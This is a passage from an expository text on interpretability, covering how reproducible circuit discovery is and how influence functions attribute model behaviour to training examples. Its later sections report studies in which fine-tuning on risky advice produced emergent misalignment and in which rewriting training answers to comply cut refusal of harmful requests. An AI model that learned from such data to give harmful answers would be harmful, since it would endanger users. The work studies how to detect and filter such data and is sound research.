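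The results fit this picture. Separate sufficient subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this evidence is only suggestive. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for whole circuits. If the contributions of edges roughly add up, a large network has so many subsets of edges that some very different ones must have almost the same total. When the answer is confident, such a small difference in the total doesn't change it.

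Patching the neurons with values from an unrelated question lowered the margin by 85% to 92% in the median case, so much of the effect came from disrupting the original answer, not just from the neurons carrying the word "Simba".

### Do different circuits work differently?

Two circuits with different edges might carry out the same computation by slightly different routes, or they might carry out different computations. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about which is more common.

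Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and should repeat the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they extracted one circuit from each of three separate samples for four frequency bands and a mixture, giving 75 circuits in total.

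In the largest model, most of the variation that made the circuits look specialised came from repeating the search. Two circuits for different bands shared 37% of their combined edges on average, and two circuits for the same band shared only 39%.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. They then computed

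transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on that band

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. In the other models, this ratio was 81% to 96%. Edges supposedly specific to rare words therefore help almost as much with common ones. Patching activations from one band into another also worked as well as patching within a band.

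To check that the test would not always find circuits interchangeable, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention, while recall from the table relied on MLP blocks. The transfer efficiency here was −6%, so the test can detect a real difference.

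Even so, the copying circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words have more edges. Their method also kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once, so it could have missed differences in where the circuits use that edge.

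European Union law requires the providers of some AI systems to document how those systems work, but such documents are of little use if two competent analysts would write contradictory ones. Mahale therefore kept the model and task fixed (GPT-2 small and IOI) and varied the analysis, including the scoring rule, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric and the threshold. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter and how many components are involved.

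The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers (41% of circuits), and that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers (28%).

Much of this contrast comes from circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and all those with 5,000 or more led to the first statement. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can share at most 0.1% of their combined edges, and about 18% of all pairs consist of these two sizes. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the statements still differed about the layers 27% of the time.

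Random circuits of the same sizes served as a control. At equal size, the full statements disagreed for 27% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42% of pairs of random ones. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about the model, but the analyst's choices also have a large effect.

The conflict with Bayat Makou and colleagues concerns function. Mahale checked whether two circuits get the same prompts right, using *Cohen's kappa*:

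kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if the circuits always succeed and fail together, and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, given their accuracies. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
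| Task | Copying, with a smaller study of subject-verb agreement | IOI |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main discovery method | ACDC | Gradient scores |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Mainly the settings of the analysis |
| Test of function | Whether edges found in one condition help in others | Whether circuits fail on the same prompts |

The last row explains much of the disagreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured how often two circuits were both right or both wrong on an example. In the four larger models, this happened 78% to 93% of the time, but the circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. Two circuits that were each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples, and at 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. The kappa for Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits could therefore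 also be close to zero. Their evidence that the circuits are interchangeable comes from the transfer and patching tests, which Mahale didn't run.

Kappa also needs to be interpreted differently for accurate and inaccurate circuits. Mahale's least accurate circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the rate from guessing between two names. Circuits that can't do the task would be expected to fail on different prompts. His most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, and kappa was still below 0.05. Their kappa depends on a few errors, which could come from the ablation rather than a different mechanism.

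The other differences in the table also matter. The copying task probably has one main mechanism in these models, the induction heads, whereas GPT-2 small has several overlapping groups of heads for IOI. Changing the ablation or the metric, as Mahale did, also changes what the circuit has to do. I expect his design to produce more varied circuits and more varied behaviour, even if most circuits for a fixed question were interchangeable.

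Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task, so the amount of disagreement could be quite different in other models or tasks. A fairer comparison would apply the transfer test to accurate IOI circuits of equal size that differ only in the settings used to find them.

### What "the circuit for a task" can mean

The evidence supports weaker readings of "the circuit for a task" than the one the phrase suggests, which is that a network has a single circuit for each task. These weaker readings suit different purposes.

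The weakest claim is that a subgraph is enough to produce a behaviour on certain prompts, given a particular metric and ablation. One faithful circuit establishes this, and finding others doesn't refute it. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may be all we need to predict or control what a network does. They compare it to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways, with different underlying quantities but the same predictions.

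A stronger reading is that the circuit contains the edges that repeated searches agree on. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. Requiring an edge to appear in all five of their conditions was too strict. In the largest model, the edges that met this requirement recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions closed 99% or more of the accuracy gap between the edges shared by all five and the full circuits.

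The OR network shows why. If one run keeps a and another keeps b, their circuits share no edges, although both work. A majority vote over three runs would keep one of the two inputs. But a vote can still fail if there are three redundant inputs and each survives in a third of the runs, because none would get a majority.

We could also keep every edge's score without setting a cutoff for which edges belong to the circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls this a *soft circuit*. Each edge's score is the average change in the metric when we ablate that edge alone, and we compare two soft circuits by the rank correlation of their scores. Sun computed soft circuits in Gemma 2 2B for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differ in how many digits each number has. All 64 kinds form one group if a correlation of 0.4 is enough to link two of them.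 Raising the threshold to 0.6 splits them into about five groups and separates problems whose first number is longer from those whose second number is longer.

Whether Gemma has one circuit for addition or five therefore depends on how different two subgraphs must be to count as separate circuits. The split does correspond to a difference in behaviour, since swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This is better evidence of different processing than a difference in edges alone. Like one-at-a-time ablation, however, soft circuits can miss redundant edges.

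The strongest reading is that the model relies only on this circuit. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs something close to this, because a second route would leave the ability in place. The relevant test is completeness, preferably followed by a new search for circuits that avoid the edges already found. A high faithfulness score doesn't help show that there is no second route.

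For claims about where a behaviour is located, Mahale proposes listing all the settings a competent analyst could defend and reporting the share that supports the claim. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers, 44% to late layers and 9% to the middle.

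## Influence functions: training examples as causes

The units in earlier sections are inputs to a trained network or parts of one, so we can change a unit and run the network again. Removing a training example is different, because it means training another network. Let θ be the network's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and let m(θ) be the metric, such as the model's *loss* on one test question. The loss is the error that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct next token. The *leave-one-out effect* of an example z is

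leave-one-out effect = m(θ trained without z) − m(θ trained on all examples)

When the metric is a loss, a positive effect means z helped, since the loss is higher without it. Measuring the effects directly takes one training run per example. *Influence functions*, a technique from robust statistics, estimate them all from a single trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute these estimates for neural networks.

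### From removing an example to reweighting it

Suppose training minimises J(θ), the average loss over n examples. We give z a small extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Here L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Ordinary training has ε = 0, and setting ε to −1/n removes z by cancelling its share of the average. The estimate follows in four steps.

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0 for every ε.
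2. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J.
3. Solving for the derivative gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).
4. Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated change in θ, and the chain rule turns it into a change in the metric:

leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/n) ∇m · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, so it is roughly the direction in which the parameters move when z is removed from the training set. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian makes the estimated move larger in directions where the curvature is low.

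Koh and Liang show why the Hessian matters with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training images that make the model worse at recognising a test image of a 7 are also 7s. Without H⁻¹, the calculation scores every training 7 as helpful, because pixel values are never negative.

In a small example, a model with one parameter, θ, is trained on the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 5, and its loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 2. There, the loss on the 5 has gradient 2 − 5 = −3, and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated change in θ from removing the 5 is ¼ × (−3) = −0.75. The mean of the remaining numbers is 1, so the true change is −1.

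The error arises because the slope changes with the weight given to the 5. If that weight is w, the mean is (3 + 5w)/(3 + w), whose slope is 0.75 at w = 1 and 1.33 at w = 0. The average slope between the two is exactly 1, which is the true effect. We could correct the estimate by averaging the slope, as integrated gradients does, but for a neural network that would require training a new model at each weight. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true effect.

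Influence functions approximate the effect of retraining without an example, just as attribution patching approximates the effect of activation patching. Both methods multiply a derivative by the full size of a change. For influence functions, that change is reducing the example's weight in the training loss from 1 to 0. The inverse Hessian appears only because this change affects the metric through training.

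### What breaks in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Both assumptions hold for logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters, and Koh and Liang's estimates for that model closely matched the results of retraining. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. Their loss has many minima, and the Hessian can have directions with zero or negative curvature, so its inverse may not exist or may give a parameter change in the wrong direction.

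The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton* matrix, which is computed as if the network were linear in its parameters and so never has negative curvature, and to add a constant λ, called *damping*, to the curvature in every direction. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the remaining difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts.

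| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | The estimate starts from the trained parameters, while retraining starts from scratch and may reach another minimum |
| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones |
| Non-convergence gap | Further training also improves the fit to all the other examples |
| Linearisation error | The estimate treats a curved response as a straight line |
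| Solver error | The inverse Hessian is itself approximate |

In experiments with image classifiers, small language models and several other networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues call these "gaps" because they come from answering a different question, whereas the other two are real errors. The question that influence functions do answer involves the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. It starts from the trained parameters and minimises

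(change in predictions on the training set) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from the trained parameters)²

This describes how the parameters would change if we adjusted the existing model to do worse on z while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to what they were. Bae and colleagues deleted random training examples one at a time and compared the influence estimates for the test loss with three ways of measuring the effect. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits.

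| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They used only 20 deletions per network, so the individual correlations are uncertain, but the first and last columns clearly differ. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suited to estimating what a model would have been like if a publisher had withheld its books.

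The PBRF also depends on the damping term λ, which the analyst chooses. In the example of the mean, λ = 1 doubles the curvature and halves the estimate to −0.375. Analysts who choose different values of λ are therefore asking slightly different questions.

### Approximating the Hessian

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Koh and Liang avoid building it. They compute H⁻¹∇m once for each test question and take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. One way to find H⁻¹∇m is to start with v = ∇m and repeat

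new estimate = v + (I − H) × old estimate

where I is the identity matrix. If H is the single number 0.5 and v is 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, which approach 1/0.5 = 2. Each step needs only the product of H with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

Methods for larger models simplify the Hessian itself.

*Gradient similarity* ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix, so an example's score is the dot product of its gradient with that of the test question. The implied estimate of how far the parameters would move can be badly wrong. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same gradient moves the parameters 100 times as far in the second direction, but gradient similarity gives both directions equal weight.

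*TRAK* compresses each example's gradient with a random projection and uses a Gauss-Newton approximation of the curvature. It can also average over several trained models. *TrackStar*, a related method, estimates the curvature from how compressed gradients vary together.

*EK-FAC* keeps more of the curvature but treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. EK-FAC approximates this part with two matrices of a million entries each, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction the two matrices define. *K-FAC* is the same method without the correction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to large language models and took the PBRF as its target,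 since such models are rarely trained to a minimum.

### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach, called *unrolling*, doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Training is a sequence of small updates, and each update depends on the weights of the examples in it, so we can apply the chain rule to the whole run and compute how the final metric depends on each example's weight.

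For the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 5, we start from θ = 0 and take one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5. This gives θ = 1, short of the minimum at 2. If we give the 5 a weight of zero during that step, we get θ = 0.375, so the true effect of removing it is −0.625. Differentiating through the step gives exactly this value. The influence formula at θ = 1 gives ¼ × (1 − 5) = −1 because it assumes that training has finished.

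Unrolling a real training run takes a lot of computation because the run has so many steps. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the typical gradient and curvature stay constant within each. Within a segment, a small disturbance to a parameter then shrinks by the same factor at every step. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01, that factor is 0.99, and after 100 steps about e⁻¹, or 37%, of the disturbance remains. As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, SOURCE can compute such exponentials for whole matrices from the EK-FAC approximation. SOURCE is most useful when a model has not converged or was trained in several stages.

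In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the derivative exactly by working backwards through the stored training run, one step at a time, and adding up each example's contributions. To test the method, they removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and calculated the *linear datamodeling score*, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses. MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier, while existing methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than chance.

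MAGIC's scores fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data, because the method still uses a straight-line approximation. It also requires *smooth* training, in which a small change in the weights of the data changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth unless modified. One workaround is to start attribution after a few hundred training steps, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps.

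The other limitation is that each test question requires its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes. Differentiation is linear, so one pass can measure any weighted combination of test questions. They choose a few informative combinations and use them to estimate the scores for individual questions. The best combinations depend on the goal. Questions with large scores matter most for making the scores accurate, but every question counts equally for predicting the results of retraining.

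### This model or a newly trained one

Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. A single retraining without z therefore measures the effect of z plus the difference between two random runs.

This noise can be much larger than the effect of removing z. Suppose the loss on a test question has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, and removing z raises the average loss by 0.001. We would need 20,000 runs with z and 20,000 without it to bring the standard error of the difference down to the size of the effect. Some of the poor agreement between influence estimates and retraining may therefore come from noise in the retraining.

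Ilyas and Engstrom separate two questions that people often confuse. The first is how models trained without z would differ on average. No method can perfectly predict a single run in this case, because the result depends partly on chance. The second is how this particular model would have turned out without z, given the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. The result then depends only on the data, and MAGIC predicts this second effect very well.

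Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a harmful answer probably wants to know how training examples affected that particular model. A company deciding whether to license a dataset for its next model needs the average effect across training runs, because the randomness in the next run will be different. We can estimate the average by repeating the single-model calculation for several random seeds, but we can't recover one model's result from the average.

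Even for a single model, training "without z" can mean more than one thing. MAGIC gives the removed example a weight of zero, which leaves a gap in its batch. Deleting the example from the file instead might move every later example up by one place, which could change the whole run. Setting the weight to zero is better for isolating the example's contribution.

### Retraining with and without a property

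A high score on random subsets doesn't guarantee that the model learned a particular thing from the top-ranked examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence their filters could find with a certain property and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model had learned the property, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

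One of the properties was the use of *negative polarity items*, words such as "anymore" that need a negative context. The largest model preferred correct sentences with these words 86% of the time when trained on the full data, and 54% of the time when trained without the removed sentences. So the model had learned the rule from the removed sentences, taken together.

The researchers scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one. Like a logit difference, this cancels any influence shared by the two test sentences. The table shows the share of the ten top-scoring training sentences that had the property, taken from whichever of the three methods tested (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) gave the highest share.

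| Property | Example | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Question word order | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | Up to 30% |
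| Facts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 35% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity did worst overall. BM25, a search formula that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones, found the reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

Many of the misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it can teach the model that "boy" goes with "his" and not "her". For facts, the hit rate depends heavily on what counts as a hit. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 19% of the top K-FAC sentences named both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% named only one. Sindlinger and colleagues counted only sentences with both names as hits, although their filter had also removed many sentences with just one. Some of the sentences counted as misses may therefore have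 helped teach the model the fact.

Facts were also harder to remove than grammar. Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, and in the Wikipedia experiment the full model got only 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong. The study used one random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### One fact in fifty documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about 50 made-up functions, each of which returns a constant value. They invented the functions so that they would know which documents the model had learned each value from. Each function had N documents with different wording, and they scored an attribution method by the share of those documents that appeared among its N highest-ranked ones.

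| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | About 0.9 | Below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |

A random ranking would find 2% of the right documents in either case, so having more documents to find does not fully explain the decline. The other gradient-based methods, including SOURCE, stayed below 0.35 throughout. BM25 did well because the function names are unique. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents worded like the test question, TRAK's recall fell to zero.

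Part of the reason is that the documents are redundant, as in overdetermination. If 50 documents state the same fact, a model trained without one of them will probably still learn it from the other 49. Each document's leave-one-out effect is then close to zero, even though the 50 together are the model's only source for the fact. An accurate method should therefore give each of them a low score, and a little noise is enough to rank irrelevant documents above them.

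If any one of the 50 documents is sufficient, the Shapley value gives each a fiftieth of the credit. That would distinguish them from irrelevant documents, but computing these values requires training on many different subsets of the data.

### A few decisive tokens

Another reason is that most words in a document have nothing to do with the fact. The gradient for a document is the average of the gradients for its tokens, so we can split its influence score into one score per token. Suppose one token in a 200-token document scores 10 and the others have random scores around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In the average, that token contributes 10/200 = 0.05, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1/√200 = 0.07. The noise hides the token's contribution to the document's score, although a score of 10 is obvious when we look at tokens individually.

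Yu and colleagues therefore averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. They also changed the loss. Standard training minimises *cross-entropy*, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. The *negative log-odds* is −log(p/(1 − p)). Differentiating both gives

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

A token's cross-entropy gradient is 1% of its log-odds gradient when the model predicts the token with probability 0.99, and 50% when the probability is 0.5. The better the model has learned a fact, the less the token that states it contributes to the document's score. Redundancy probably makes this worse, because a model trained on 50 documents that state the same fact predicts it confidently in each of them.

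Yu and colleagues tested both changes on gradient similarity, with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of misleading ones.

| Loss | All tokens | Ten highest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The original recall of 0.01 is what a random ranking would give. With both changes, the ranking was perfect.

These scores no longer estimate the leave-one-out effect, because the model was trained with cross-entropy. But they did identify documents that mattered as a group. On a separate set of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained. With TRAK, switching to log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%. With EK-FAC, both changes together increased it from 30% to 46%. Choosing the top tokens made little difference here, perhaps because the relevant evidence was spread over more of each document.

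A token's score also doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* points out that the network's activations at each position depend on the preceding words, so "Warsaw" may score highly because of what came before it.

The choice of unit can also produce misleading results. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every sentence's gradient to the same length, which stops a few sentences with huge gradients from dominating the ranking. However, the scaling also gave high scores to fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", because a single name makes up so much of a short sentence.

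### Groups of examples

Since redundant examples matter only together, we might score whole groups, such as all the documents from one publisher. The influence estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates, but the true effect of removing the group often differs from that sum. In the example of the mean, the estimates for removing the 5 and one of the 1s are −0.75 and +0.25, for a total of −0.5. Removing both leaves a mean of 1, so the true effect is −1.

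*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term that includes interactions between the removed examples. In this case, the second-order estimate is −0.75. For linear models, the correction brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining. In neural networks, removing a larger group also makes retraining more likely to end in a different minimum, which a better approximation around the original minimum can't predict.

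Some behaviours may not come from any small group of training examples. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and scored each example's contribution to seven behaviours, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an issue. They removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, removing these examples worked no better than removing random ones, whether they scored examples with EK-FAC, the model's activations or another language model as a judge. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception.

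One of the behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained such a phrase, yet removing the top-scoring 10% of examples did not reduce the behaviour. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours to some extent. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned them at an earlier stage, as parts of an assistant-like character that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings out. If so, the behaviours come from data that they did not score, and the fine-tuning examples only trigger them, so when some examples are removed, many others can still do so.

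The methods did better when the source was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Training on such advice makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. They again removed half the data and retrained.

| How they chose the 6,000 removed examples | Share of the risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
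|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations during fine-tuning | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but the model retrained after EK-FAC filtering gave about twice as many harmful answers as the one retrained after activation filtering. The risky examples therefore don't seem to be equally important, and counting how many a method finds is a poor substitute for retraining.

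### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Influence functions predict what happens when an example's weight changes. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared changing an example's weight with changing its content. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most strengthened or weakened a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. Each intervention covered 2.5% of the data.

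Deleting or doubling the selected training examples had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. Changing their weight by other amounts did not help. Rewriting their answers as refusals made the model refuse more often, and rewriting them to answer the question made it refuse less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

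Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table gives scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher is safer. The selected examples are those EK-FAC predicted would strengthen refusal.

| Intervention | WJB-Harmful, selected | WJB-Harmful, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
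| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

On the first benchmark, rewriting random training examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones, so most of the effect there came from the rewriting itself. On the second benchmark, the choice of examples clearly mattered. Rewriting examples to refuse also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

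The difference between deleting and rewriting is partly a difference in baseline. Deletion compares an example with nothing, like zero ablation, whereas rewriting compares it with a contrasting example, like activation patching. Koh and Liang had already derived an influence estimate for replacing z with z′:

change in θ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z′, θ) − ∇L(z, θ)]

If we replace the 5 with a 1 in the example of the mean, the estimated change is −¼ × [1 − (−3)] = −1, which is exact. The estimate for deletion was wrong because deletion, unlike replacement, changes the total weight of the data.

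Redundancy may explain why rewriting an example has a larger effect than deleting it. After a deletion, the model can still learn the behaviour from thousands of other examples and from earlier stages of training, while a rewritten example trains it against the behaviour. A large effect from rewriting therefore shows that the example is an effective place to change the data, which may be all a developer needs, but it doesn't show that the original example was an important cause of the behaviour.

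### Influence on a concept

Most of these methods measure a training example's influence on the loss for particular test sentences, and that loss depends on every word in them. If a model answers a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentions privacy and identity checks, legal documents in the training data may score highly because they make those words more likely.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the metric instead. They take a direction v in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil", and measure influence on the activation along it:

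concept influence of z = ∇(v · activation) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

up to sign. The direction can come from a linear classifier or be a learned feature. For the answer about revenge, they grouped the training data by the learned features that were active in it. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms and tax relief highly, while concept influence favoured groups about criminality and historical oppression, most of whose influence came from the harmful half of the training data.

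They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples contained something harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice. Removing the examples with the highest concept influence and retraining reduced the model's "evil" score more than removing those chosen with ordinary influence functions.

If we ignore the Hessian and the other derivatives with respect to the parameters, concept influence reduces to much simpler scores. The simplest, called a *vector filter*, is the dot product of v with each training example's activation. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence. On a real dataset of conversations, training on the 5% that the filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset (67), and an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

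But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which can make a model behave badly even though they don't look evil. The filter measures how strongly an example expresses the concept, not how training on that example would change the model. All of these scores also depend on v, so if v represents the concept poorly, they will pick out the wrong examples however accurate the Hessian is.
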